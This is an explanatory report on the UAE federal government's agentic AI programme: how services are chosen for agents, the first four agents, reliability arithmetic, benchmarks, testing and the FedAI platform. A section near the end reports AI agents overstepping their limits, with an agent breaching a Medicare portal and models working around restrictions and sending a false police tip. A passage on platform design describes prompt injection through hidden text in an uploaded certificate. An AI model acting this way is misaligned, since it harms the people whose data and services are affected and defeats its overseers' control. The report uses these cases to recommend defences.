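| Cabinet adviser | Unclear | Would analyse proposals and recommend decisions | No | Once in use |
| Labour ministry transactions | Yes | Unclear | Unknown | Yes |

The HR AI Agent and the TAMM AI Assistant are the most likely to qualify as agents under the strict definition, because both can act in other systems. It is harder to tell whether they choose their own steps, but an unusual request would help show it. If an employee asked for three weeks of leave that ran past the end of their contract, a scripted assistant would recognise the word "leave", fill in the form and submit it. An agent would notice that the leave ran past the contract's end date, look for a renewal and ask the employee or the HR department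 what to do.

AutoGov shows why autonomy alone is a poor test. It acts with less human involvement than anything else in the table and fits the prime minister's April description of a series of actions "without human intervention", but a standing order at a bank fits that description too. The assistants that advise the Cabinet, by contrast, only produce advice, though they may well plan their own research, and many software engineers would call them agents for that reason.

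The distinction may soon matter legally as well. A new decree-law requires human review of AI-generated decisions, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). Depending on how the law defines AI, a ministry could find it convenient to call the same renewal software an agent when reporting on the target and a set of fixed rules when deciding whether a person must review the results.

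In April 2026, the federal government had only one plausible agent under the strict definition, and it served the government's own employees. Under the loose definition, the government had already made substantial progress, and the labour ministry could count millions of transactions without building anything new.

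## How ministries choose which work to give to agents

Federal entities had hardly any agents in April 2026, so they had to find almost all of the promised half in work that officials were already doing or that already ran on fixed rules. On 18 May the Cabinet approved a first list of public services to convert and told every entity to form a team for the project. It did not explain how it had drawn up the list. More than three weeks later, on 10 June, officials from 50 entities met in Dubai to discuss how to choose work, according to Aletihad's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities* (2026).

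### The team in each entity

The minister or head of an entity leads its team of senior managers, which also oversees digital infrastructure, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*.

Putting the minister in charge helps because the minister can give orders to all the departments involved. An agent that renews permits, for example, needs records from the IT department, a new process from the service department and money from the finance department. The Dubai Media Office text on team membership does not mention lawyers, internal auditors or complaints staff, who are most likely to know which decisions go wrong, though an entity can presumably add them.

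The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs coordinates the teams through separate tracks. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, heads the track for internal operations, and Mohamed bin Taliah, an assistant minister, heads the track for public services.

### The survey and the ten areas of internal work

Al Hammadi's track began with a survey of what federal entities do and which applications they already have. According to Aletihad's English text, this work had already "culminated" in a federal implementation plan, but in Al Bayan's Arabic text the plan was still the goal. The Arabic version makes more sense, because one purpose of the June workshop was to carry out the survey.

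More than 140 of the officials at the workshop worked on internal operations and identified "10 key areas". The English announcement lists these:

- personnel;
- purchasing and contracts;
- finance and administration;
- work on legislation;
- internal audit;
- digital projects and IT support;
- communications and media relations;
- the running and maintenance of buildings;
- operations that ministries and federal entities share.

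That makes nine areas, but Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* reached ten by counting maintenance separately. The tenth may instead be "other operations", the last item in the Arabic list. If so, it is a catch-all that could include work specific to one entity, such as inspecting factories.

These areas suit a large programme because nearly every entity does the same work. An agent that can check invoices for one ministry could probably do so for the others with small changes. Mistakes also tend to stay inside government, where a colleague may notice them. Internal audit is an exception, since auditors are supposed to catch mistakes made by other staff and agents.

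### The criteria

The officials at the workshop discussed three kinds of criteria:

- scale, meaning the volume and frequency of the work, the number of transactions a year, and the number and type of people who benefit;
- readiness, meaning clear written procedures, up-to-date data and the existing level of automation;
- the expected effect on service quality, cost efficiency and customer satisfaction.

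Al Bayan also lists the complexity of the service, which is missing from the English versions.

The government has not published a scoring scale, weights or a minimum score, so two ministries could apply the same list quite differently. It is also unclear whether some criteria count for or against a service. Complexity could count against a service, because an agent is more likely to fail at it, or in its favour, because fixed rules cannot handle it. Existing automation makes it easier to connect an agent but leaves less for the agent to improve. In the official text, automation is a sign of readiness, which favours services that already run mostly by themselves.

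The emphasis on scale is good for the public because it pushes ministers towards the busiest services, whereas the 50 per cent target gives them just as much credit for converting rarely used ones.

### A worked example

A hypothetical ministry handles a million permit renewals a year and 900 requests for a hardship exemption, in which somebody who cannot afford a fine asks an official to cancel it. The table scores both types of work from 1 (weak case for an agent) to 5 (strong case). The scores are illustrative, and every criterion has the same weight.

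| Criterion | Permit renewal | Hardship exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 5 | 1 |
| Frequency | 5 | 2 |
| Number of beneficiaries | 5 | 1 |
| Clarity of written procedures | 5 | 2 |
| Data readiness | 4 | 2 |
| Existing automation | 4 | 1 |
| Expected effect | 4 | 3 |
| **Total out of 35** | **32** | **12** |

The renewal scores higher than the exemption on every criterion, so it ranks first however the criteria are weighted. Written rules settle almost every renewal, and the ministry already holds the expiry date and the insurance record. For an exemption, an official reads a letter about an illness or a lost job, compares it with bank statements and judges whether the fine would be unreasonable. Two good officials might disagree, so the ministry also lacks a reliable set of right answers for testing an agent.

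Starting with the renewal is sensible, but the criteria also favour the work that least needs an agent. Fixed rules could handle most renewals at lower cost. An AI model would be more useful for the exemption, where it could read forty pages of medical and financial records and summarise them for the official who decides. This work would need only the lowest degree of autonomy, but a ministry that followed the list would rank it near the bottom.

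The published criteria leave out how much harm a wrong decision would do and how easily the ministry could reverse it. Including these factors would not change the order here, because a wrongly refused exemption can push a family into debt, while the ministry can usually correct a mistaken renewal within days.

The omission matters more for busy services that take something away from people. Suppose the same ministry cancels 200,000 permits a year after employers report that workers have stopped turning up. The procedure is clear and the data are in the system, so cancellation might score 29, almost as high as renewal. But if an employer's report is false, the worker could lose their job and leave the country before anyone reads their complaint.

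Under the criteria, high volume counts only as a reason to use an agent, but it also increases the total harm from errors. An agent that wrongly cancelled 1 per cent of those permits would harm 2,000 people a year, while one that got 10 per cent of hardship requests wrong would make 90 mistakes.

A ministry would do better to choose the service with the existing criteria and then set the agent's autonomy for each type of decision, according to how harmful and how reversible a mistake would be. An agent might issue renewals alone, prepare cancellations for an official to approve, and only summarise the files for hardship requests. If the ministry instead added harm as another row in the table, high scores in the other rows would outweigh it.

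The government is aware of such risks, and an earlier federal guide, *AI Adoption Guideline in Government Services*, has a section on managing them. A team might also think about harm when it considers who uses a service, but if rushed, it could work through the whole published list without asking what happens when the agent is wrong.

### The 90-day cycle

Each entity had 90 days, until 8 September, to take one service or operation through exploration, design and implementation planning. The last phase required only a list of what the agent would need and a first plan, not a working agent.

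Yet the official announcement also promised twice that entities would launch their chosen services within the same period. News outlets handled the contradiction differently. Sharjah 24's *UAE advances government AI transformation plan* (2026) kept the three phases but left out the launch. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East put the launch after the phases. Middle East AI News included both requirements in one article, writing that entities had to "begin implementing" an agent and complete a "full agentic AI service launch".

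The planning version is more realistic. An entity can choose a service and redesign it on paper in three months, but it would struggle to also buy the software, connect the databases and test the agent, especially since the Cabinet did not approve the shared platform until November.

The Ministerial Council reviewed the project three weeks into the cycle. It discussed the timeframe and proposed projects in areas such as business, corporate governance and cybersecurity, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026). That account includes no results from the entities.

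On 21 August, 72 days into the cycle, Al Bayan reported that the project's National Committee had issued a guide to designing services with agents. It covers some of what the selection criteria leave out. Under the guide, an agent should get the user's consent before it acts, and when it passes an unusual case to an official, it should hand over the full details so the user does not have to start again. Users should also be able to question, correct or object to the result.

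These rules are good, but they came after an entity on schedule would have finished much of its design. They also work better for services that people request than for decisions that a ministry makes against them, since a worker, for example, will not consent to an agent cancelling their permit.

At the workshop that introduced the guide, bin Taliah said that a real agent plans how to complete a request, carries out the steps itself and handles exceptional cases. He added that the government would judge agents by whether they complete the service, not by how many messages they exchange with users. This standard is much stricter than the November strategy's "supported by Agentic AI" and would exclude most chatbots.

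### What the entities had produced by September

On 9 September, the day after the 90 days ended, the Ministerial Council cleared the project for implementation, according to Middle East AI News. The first phase had produced the survey, a set of priorities, some staff training and proposals from the entities. Al Bayan reported that the Council looked at projects, services and operations that the government would launch in the coming phase, but did not name them or say how many there were. TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project* also placed the use of agents in the second phase.

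If the June announcement promised 50 working services, the entities almost certainly missed the deadline, though a few may have started using an agent without announcing it. If it promised 50 plans, they may well have met the deadline, but nobody outside government can check how many did. The government could settle this by publishing the 50 choices and the date each agent handled its first real case.

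The Council also reviewed plans for internal competitions in which employees help develop agents. These could help ministries choose better work for agents, because a clerk who retypes the same passport number into three systems knows about a problem that may never reach the minister's team.

### The strategic track

The June criteria suit work that arrives as thousands of similar cases, but in August the National Committee extended the project to strategic work, which doesn't arrive that way. More than 100 officials attended the workshop that opened this strategic track in Dubai on 9 August, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*. The track covers seven areas: strategies and projects, foresight, policy, how government is organised and governed, government performance, global competitiveness, and government innovation.

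Huda Al Hashemi, an assistant minister for Cabinet affairs, heads the track. Participants discussed how to identify and classify strategic tasks, which should come first, and when to convert them, according to Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making*. They also adopted the principle that humans lead and AI enables. The announcement does not list the priority tasks or explain how officials chose them. The June criteria would not have helped much with that choice, since a ministry that writes one strategy every few years would give that task the lowest score for volume.

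Such work is harder to check than a transaction. A permit renewal nearly always has a right answer, so if officials recheck 400 random renewals and find mistakes in 5 per cent, the error rate across all renewals is probably between about 3 and 7 per cent.

A ministry cannot do the same for policy. Suppose an agent recommends raising the minimum salary for a type of work visa and the Cabinet agrees. The effects will take years to appear and will depend on the economy, and nobody will see what would have happened under the old rule. Ministers will probably have changed the proposal too, so if the result is bad, it will be unclear whether the agent's advice or their changes caused it.

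Foresight is easier to check if the agent has to make forecasts that can turn out to be wrong. For example, it could give a 70 per cent chance that hospitals will have more than 5,000 unfilled nursing posts at the end of 2027, which officials can later compare with the actual number. A forecast that "demand for nurses will grow" is too vague to be of much use. If the agent makes a hundred forecasts at 70 per cent, about 70 of them should come true.

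Having an agent report on ministries' performance creates another problem, because it would also be reporting on how well they are adopting agents. If it leaves out a weak result, ministers may not notice, since they would be reading its summary instead of the data. Officials can check a sample of its statements against the records, but they would also have to look for important facts it omitted.

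The November strategy's target of halving the time spent drafting strategies adds to the difficulty. A ministry can measure the hours it saved within a month, but it may need years to learn that a strategy was bad. In the meantime, it could ask outside experts to compare drafts by officials and by agents without telling them which is which. The experts might still prefer the better-written draft, so they would need to check each draft's facts and assumptions before marking it.

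## The first four federal agents, and testing whether an agent is reliable

The first four agents of the Agentic AI Project cover procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support. The government launched them at the Abu Dhabi retreat on 20 May, eight months after FAHR launched its HR AI Agent.

### What the four agents do

The government has not stated how far any of the four agents may act alone, so the last column of this table is an inference from Dubai Media Office's descriptions.

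| Agent | Who uses it | What it does | Likely degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Staff who buy goods and services | Supports them and streamlines the search for suppliers | Assists |
| Tax audit | Presumably tax auditors | Helps to verify data and review tax files | Assists |
| Customer service | Staff who answer the public | Finds information for them quickly | Assists |
| Technical support | IT teams | Manages IT services and helps to fix faults | Assists, and may do small tasks alone |

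None of the four official descriptions mentions a decision that an agent makes, so they fall well short of the April promise of action without human intervention. The customer service agent may not be an agent in the strict sense, since it finds information for officials, which is the job of a search tool. The technical support agent comes closest to the promise because it "manages" IT services, which could mean that it resets passwords without asking anybody, or that it sorts requests into queues.

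Some press reports made the launch sound bolder than the official text did. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services* used the phrase "autonomous AI execution", which does not appear in the official text. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Rolls Out 4 AI Agents to Speed Procurement, Audits, and Support* called the launch a major step towards automating public services, but none of the four agents deals with the public directly. They would count towards the target for internal operations and probably not towards the one for services. Emirates247's *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) was more accurate in calling them "AI assistants".

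Starting at the lowest degree of autonomy is sensible because an official can catch a bad answer before it does harm. The tax audit agent needs more care than the others. The government has not explained whether the agent helps choose which companies to audit or only checks files that auditors have already opened. If it ranks companies by how suspicious their returns look, auditors may never open the files at the bottom of the list, and a company wrongly placed at the top could face months of questions, even though an auditor would still make every formal decision.

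### Results since the launch

None of the official announcements since May gives results for any of the four agents, and it is unclear how widely staff use them. Middle East AI News described the launch as a move to "live operational deployment", but TAG 91.1 reported that in September the Ministerial Council placed the use of agentic AI in the project's second phase. Both accounts could be right if the four agents began as small trials.

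The impressive figures that ministries have published for the same kinds of work are not results of the new agents. The time to buy an item from the federal catalogue fell from more than 60 days to less than six minutes, according to an award press release published by Mid-East.Info, *Ministry of Finance Wins Procurement Excellence Award at the World Procurement Awards*. But the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance launches expanded digital procurement platform catalogue* had reported the same drop before the procurement agent existed. The simplest explanation is that the ministry had already negotiated prices with suppliers, so a buyer only had to place an order.

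The UAE finance ministry's call centre resolved 97 per cent of enquiries at the first contact in the first half of 2026 and answered calls in eight seconds on average, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (2026). The ministry credits several AI tools, including one that judges a caller's mood from their voice, but does not mention the customer service agent, which existed for only the last six weeks of that period. It compares its results with its own targets and not with the previous year's results, so nobody outside the ministry can tell how much the AI tools helped. A proper trial would randomly send some calls to staff without the tools and compare the accuracy of the answers in both groups.

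There is even less information on tax audits. Gulf News' *Smart kiosks, digital invoices cut processing times in UAE's evolving tax ecosystem* reports Dh3.72 billion in VAT refunds to citizens who built homes, but that total covers only the period to the end of March and is unrelated to audits. The Federal Tax Authority already had FTAGPT, an assistant that answers its employees' questions about tax law, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's FTA launches AI tools to simplify tax filing, support taxpayers* (2025). The audit agent may build on FTAGPT.

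Most of these figures measure speed or use, as does a more recent claim in Technical Review Middle East's *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes* that agentic AI cut transaction times in 19 industry ministry services from five days to five minutes. Those services connect to Mira, which does not open to the public until March 2027, so the figure cannot yet describe ordinary use. At the May retreat, the head of ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, reported that use of agentic AI there had reached 80 per cent over 90 days. This is decent evidence that employees find the tools helpful, but it doesn't show how often the tools are wrong.

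### How small errors add up

An agent that renews a work permit might take ten steps, from fetching the employee's record to issuing the document. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90 per cent. At 95 per cent per step, the chance falls to about 60 per cent, so about two renewals in five would contain a mistake.

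Even an agent that gets 99 per cent of whole cases right would make many mistakes at the scale of a government. The labour ministry counted over 16 million "AI-powered" transactions in half a year, and a 1 per cent error rate across those would mean over 160,000 mistakes.

The easiest way to raise the ten-step success rate is to have ordinary software do some of the steps instead of the AI model. Software can compare an expiry date with today's date and almost never gets it wrong. If fixed rules handle seven of the ten steps, and the model gets each of the other three right 95 per cent of the time, about 86 per cent of renewals succeed instead of 60 per cent.

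Checks and retries also help. Suppose the model still gets each of the ten steps right 95 per cent of the time, but a check after each step catches four out of five mistakes and makes the agent try again. Each step then succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time, and the whole renewal succeeds about 89 per cent of the time. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent has misunderstood a rule, it will probably make the same mistake again, and the case should go to an official. Retries are of little use without checks, because nothing shows which steps to repeat.

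Human review trades officials' time against the number of mistakes that remain. The table below compares three ways to look for the 10,000 wrong decisions in a million. It assumes that officials who check every case spend three minutes on each and catch 70 per cent of the mistakes they see, while those who check only 50,000 cases spend ten minutes on each and catch 90 per cent. It also assumes that the 50,000 cases that software flags as doubtful contain 6,000 of the mistakes.

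| What officials check | Hours of work | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 50,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| 50,000 doubtful cases | 8,300 | 5,400 | 4,600 |
| 50,000 random cases | 8,300 | 450 | 9,550 |

Checking the doubtful cases catches most of the errors a full check would, with a sixth of the work. Checking a random sample corrects very few errors, but a ministry still needs a random sample, though a much smaller one would do, to estimate its error rate. The doubtful cases can't be used for that estimate because they are harder than average.

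### What recent benchmarks found

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, give some idea of how often agents fail. The most relevant ones test customer service under written rules. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), from the software company Salesforce, tested sixteen AI systems on 555 tasks such as processing an order or changing a booking. Each task starts with a fresh set of invented business records, and another AI model plays the customer and replies to the agent. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement of the task, which can include taking the right actions in the right order, leaving the records in the correct state and doing nothing forbidden.

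The systems passed between 64 and 84 per cent of the tasks. Customer support, probably the closest category to a government service desk, was the hardest, with an average pass rate of 56 per cent. In one failure, the agent took the right actions in the right order and gave the customer a good reply, but charged a $15.50 purchase twice. Only a check of the customer's loyalty points revealed the mistake. A ministry that graded its agent on the quality of its replies would have counted this as a success.

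The results on following rules are more worrying for a government. In 165 of the tasks, the instructions prohibited something, such as using another customer's details or changing a protected record. The agents did or tried to do something forbidden in about 9 per cent of attempts, and they completed only 67 per cent of these tasks correctly.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran the whole benchmark three times. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 85.5 per cent of tasks on average, but passed 78.2 per cent all three times. Its failures were concentrated in 121 tasks, on which it failed roughly two attempts out of three. If the failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have passed about 63 per cent all three times. Retries therefore help less, because the agent often fails again on the same cases. But testing becomes more useful, because a ministry can find many of the difficult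 cases in advance and send them to officials.

The benchmark did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did include them, and they still had trouble being right every time. It tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group tests the same skill with small changes to the details. Each model answered every question six times.

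On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The average for the same five models fell to 86 per cent. Models with similar single-try scores can also differ a lot on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 7 points below the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try, but 29 points below it when all 16 answers had to be right.

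GPT-6.2 Astra's scores suggest that a test for this should vary the questions as well as repeat them. The model answered 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on one try and 97.5 per cent correctly four times in a row, so repeating a question made almost no difference. But it got all four versions of a question right every time in only 92.4 per cent of groups. A ministry that ran the same application through such a model ten times might conclude that it was very reliable, and then see it fail when an applicant had two employers instead of one.

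These failure rates are probably higher than those in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The questions involve no tools or databases, but almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters for any ministry that accepts photographs of documents. A single person answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on one try. A ministry should therefore compare an agent with the officials who do the work now, rather than demand perfection.

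### How to test an agent before it acts alone

The Cabinet's plan to assess agents before any wider rollout is sensible, but the government has not published a test procedure or an error rate at which it would withdraw an agent. Middle East AI News listed three phases for the 90-day cycle, and none was for testing. A ministry that wanted an agent to issue permit renewals on its own could proceed as follows.

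It would start by testing the agent on several thousand old applications in a copy of its systems, where a mistake cannot affect anyone. Two experienced officials would decide each case again beforehand, because some of the original decisions will have been wrong. The people who build the agent should not see these cases, or they may tune it to pass them.

The test set needs many applications that the agent should refuse or pass to an official. If 95 per cent of real applicants qualify, an agent that approves everyone would score 95 per cent on an ordinary sample. Many of the airline and retail tasks in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) require the agent to refuse the customer's request. The ministry should also check how the agent reached each result. *CXBench* (2026) grades the process separately from the outcome because an agent can get the right result while breaking a rule,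 for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

The number of cases limits what such a test can prove. If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the ministry needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

The ministry would then run a few hundred of the cases several times each, with and without small changes that should not affect the decision. It might spell an applicant's name "Muhammad" instead of "Mohammed", submit the form in Arabic instead of English, or put the documents in a different order. An agent that grants one version of an application and refuses another is unreliable even if its average score is high.

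Old cases cannot show how the agent handles new rules or this month's applicants, so the next stage is to run it in parallel with staff. The agent receives live applications but cannot change any records, and officials decide the same cases without seeing its answers. Suppose they disagree on 1,500 out of 50,000 applications, and a senior official finds that the agent was wrong in 900 of those and the staff in 600. The agent's error rate is then at least 1.8 per cent, against at least 1.2 per cent for the staff, so it is not ready. The true rates could be higher because the agent and the staff may have made the same mistake in some cases, so the senior official should also check a sample of the cases where they agreed.

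If the agent does as well as the staff, the ministry can let it prepare real renewals for an official to approve, and later let it issue a small share of the simplest ones without approval. The ministry should begin with decisions it can easily reverse.

Before this limited release, the ministry should publish the error rate at which it will withdraw the agent. Otherwise, officials under pressure to meet the 50 per cent target could explain away each bad week. The rule also needs a large enough sample. If the ministry accepts an error rate of 0.5 per cent, an agent at that rate would make about one mistake in a weekly sample of 200 decisions, and two or three could easily be bad luck. In a sample of 2,000, it would make about ten. If the ministry sets the limit at 20 mistakes, it has only about a 1 in 300 chance of withdrawing that agent in a given week, but about a 98 per cent chance of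 withdrawing one whose error rate has risen to 1.5 per cent.

Some mistakes are too serious to track only in a weekly average. If the agent opens the file of someone unrelated to the case, the ministry should stop the agent the same day and find out why it happened.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An agent can score well on all these tests and still do something nobody asked for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

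In October Anthropic reported similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government agencies' sites. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police marked the tip as spam and criticised the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident.

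These agents belonged to AI companies and accessed the government sites from outside. A ministry's own agent would already have a legitimate account and access to personal records, so the same tendency to work around obstacles could do more damage. A written instruction not to cancel permits is weak protection. The database itself should reject any cancellation from the renewal agent, whatever reason the agent gives.

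The renewal agent needs to read the records of the person whose permit it is renewing and to issue that permit. It does not need to search other people's files, delete anything or browse the internet. The ministry can also limit how many permits the agent issues in an hour and give it its own account, so that its actions appear separately from officials' actions in the logs. FedAI, the shared platform, would be a natural place to enforce such limits for every federal entity.

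Detecting problems quickly matters just as much. An agent that handles a million cases a year makes about 2,700 decisions a day. If a ministry took three months to notice a problem, as in the Australian case, officials might have to re-examine almost 250,000 decisions.

The technical support agent probably needs the tightest limits of the first four federal agents. IT staff can often change other people's account permissions, and an agent with the same rights could remove its own restrictions.

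## The shared platform, its suppliers and its security

A ministry can enforce limits on an agent only through the computer systems the agent uses. The government wants federal entities to share one such system, FedAI, whose launch the Cabinet approved on 25 November 2026. Little about its design is public, so this section starts with what any platform for government agents has to do.

### What an agent needs before it can act

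To do official work, an agent needs proof of who is asking, access to the right records, permission to make changes, and a log of what it did. It needs all four to process a company's request to renew an employee's work permit.

The company's clerk signs in with UAE Pass, which proves who she is but not that she may act for the company, so the platform also has to check a list of the company's authorised staff. If she left the company last week and nobody updated the list, she will pass both checks and the agent will still follow her instructions.

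The agent then reads the employee's record and the old permit. It should also see whether the employee has health insurance and when it expires, but not the policy itself, which might mention an illness.

Issuing the permit is the first step that changes an official record. When the agent submits the renewal, the permit database should check again that the insurance is valid and the company has paid its fines. The second check protects against prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions in the material an AI model reads. A model receives its own instructions and the applicant's documents as text, and it can confuse the two. An applicant could hide a line in an uploaded certificate, in white letters on a white page, that tells the agent to treat an unpaid fine as settled. Developers have made models better at ignoring such lines, but some attacks still work. A database that looks up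 the fine itself will reject the renewal even if the hidden line misleads the agent.

The log should show who made the request, which records the agent opened, which version of the model it used and what it tried to change. If the new permit has the wrong job title, an official with a full log can find out in minutes whether the clerk mistyped it, the old record was wrong or the model generated the error. The agent must not be able to edit this log.

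### What the government has announced about FedAI

The Ministerial Council reviewed plans for the platform, already called FedAI, on 9 September, according to Aletihad. Under the Cabinet's decision in November, federal entities will develop and run agents on the platform and share them with one another, and a "National AI Gateway" will provide a single secure point of access, according to Gulf News. Little else about the platform has been made public. The Cabinet approved a launch, but that doesn't show that any entity has moved an agent onto the platform. FedAI should also support Mira, the assistant for the public, according to CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026), so a working version will probably have to exist by March 2027.

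It is also unclear what will happen to GovAI, the platform on which the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was already running about 140 assistants in May. FedAI may be a larger version of GovAI or a replacement for it. If it replaces GovAI, somebody will have to move or rebuild those assistants.

The National AI Gateway could be just the page where officials sign in, but software companies usually use "AI gateway" for a program that sits between agents and AI models. Every request an agent sends to a model passes through it, so it can remove passport numbers, limit spending and switch to a second model when the first one fails. It would not cover actions an agent takes through a separate connection, such as cancelling a permit in the labour ministry's database. To control those actions, FedAI also needs a checkpoint in front of the databases.

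Sharing agents could save a lot of money. If 50 entities each paid Dh2 million for an agent that checks invoices, they would spend Dh100 million. If one entity built it for Dh4 million and the others each spent Dh300,000 adapting it, the total would be under Dh19 million. Most of the saving would disappear if every entity had a different accounting system and adapting the agent cost nearly as much as building a new one. Sharing would also help entities meet the 50 per cent target, since all 50 entities could report a converted operation after the government had built one agent.

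The strategy approved on the same day aims to have at least 90 per cent of agentic AI models and systems on "secure government infrastructure". This appears to be a share of the number of systems, regardless of their size or the sensitivity of their data. An entity with 20 agents could meet the target by keeping 18 small ones on government servers while running its two busiest public services on a company's computers abroad. A rule based on the sensitivity of the data would be safer, since it could let an agent that translates press releases run anywhere but keep one that reads medical files on government servers.

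The government has not published a budget for FedAI, and none of the November announcements gives the value of a contract. The AI models may cost far less than connecting old databases and paying staff to check the results. Federal entities complete about 308 million digital transactions a year. If agents handled half of them and used 20 US cents' worth of model time on each, the models would cost about $31 million a year.

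### One platform or many

At its April meeting, the Cabinet had already approved a guide to digital projects under which entities should avoid duplication and reuse existing tools such as digital identity, according to Dubai Media Office. It also emphasises feasibility studies and pilots.

There is a good case for sharing. Few ministries have enough security specialists to build identity checks, permissions and logs well, so some of 50 separate attempts would be weak. A shared platform would probably also break down less often. If a ministry's own platform is out of service 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and a better-staffed shared one is out for 0.1 per cent, or about nine hours, each ministry is better off sharing. But during those nine hours, permits, tax files and customs would all stop at once.

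One company's mistake can already have this effect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines and hospitals. A faulty update to an AI model could be harder to notice than those crashes. If a new version started to misread one type of insurance certificate, agents at every ministry could make the same mistake for weeks while the platform appeared to work normally. The government could reduce this risk by trying each update at one entity first and by keeping enough trained staff to handle urgent cases by hand.

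The government's answer to a shared failure is the National Cyber Crisis Management Framework, which the Cabinet approved together with FedAI. Gulf News names the framework but doesn't describe it. Such a framework would normally set out who takes charge during an attack, but it may not cover a bad model update, which is not an attack.

The best arrangement is probably one system for identity, permissions and logs, with several AI models that entities can swap. The government seems to be moving toward this. According to TAG 91.1's *H.H. Sheikh Hamdan witnesses 17 partners joining UAE Agentic AI ecosystem*, Sheikh Hamdan said FedAI would offer "a wide range of advanced AI technologies, models, platforms and solutions".

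### Shared records and pooled personal data

FedAI depends on two data policies that the Cabinet approved in April, one on official digital records and one on collecting data once and sharing it. The records policy provides for a guide to those records and continuous checks on their quality. Dubai Media Office mentions "clear governance rules" for the sharing but does not specify who may see which data.

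The records policy makes mistakes harder to notice but easier to correct. Suppose an official enters a worker's year of birth as 1978 instead of 1987. If the labour ministry and the health insurer each ask for the date, their files will differ, and somebody may investigate. If both take it from one official record, both will have the wrong year, and so will every agent that reads that record. But correcting the record fixes the mistake everywhere. Each type of record therefore needs an owner who must answer correction requests within a fixed number of days.

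The government could collect data once without putting it all in a single database. The labour ministry, for example, could keep its own records and answer questions from other entities, such as whether a person has a valid permit. Alternatively, the government could copy everything into a central store, which would be faster to search but far more damaging to lose. The April announcement does not specify which method the government will use. The choice is especially important because the 2021 personal data law (PDPL) exempted government entities when it was passed.

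On 25 November the Cabinet also approved a National Zero Trust Security Policy. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, even one from inside the government's own network, and grants only the access needed at the time. Older networks often checked users only when they entered, then let them move freely inside.

If a ministry renews a million permits a year and each application stays open for three days, about 8,200 applications are open at any time. If the renewal agent can read only those files, a hacker who steals its account gets about 8,200 people's details. If the agent can search the whole database, the hacker may get everybody's. Even with the narrower access, the ministry would have to detect the theft quickly, because the hacker could also read new applications as they arrive each day.

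The policy's text is not public, so it is unclear whether it covers agents' accounts or sets a deadline for old systems, which are often the hardest to convert. The Cabinet also approved a National Cybersecurity Index. If the index scores federal entities and the government publishes the scores, outsiders could see which ministries are falling behind.

### The first 17 partners

On 27 November the government announced 17 companies as FedAI's first partners. They work in AI, cloud computing, digital infrastructure and advanced models, according to 24.ae's *17 شريكاً لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد في حكومة الإمارات* (2026). CairoScene reported two days later that the full list was still unpublished. Six names are public. TAG 91.1 listed five of them, and Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) added the sixth.

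| Partner | Country | Main business | Published role in FedAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| e& (formerly Etisalat) | UAE | Telecoms and cloud services | None |
| Microsoft | US | Software, cloud and AI | None |
| IBM | US | Business software, cloud and consulting | None |
| Oracle | US | Databases and cloud | None |
| Google Cloud | US | Cloud and AI models | None |
| Arabic.AI | UAE | Arabic-language AI models | Arabic-language AI for government systems |

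Even Arabic.AI's role is vague. The company has its own language models, but its press release does not mention which ministry will use them or for what. It is also unclear whether any of the 17 partners has signed a contract, since "partner" can mean anything from running the servers to being available on request. The 17 are separate from the nine companies that will help train federal employees, which *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) covered on the same day.

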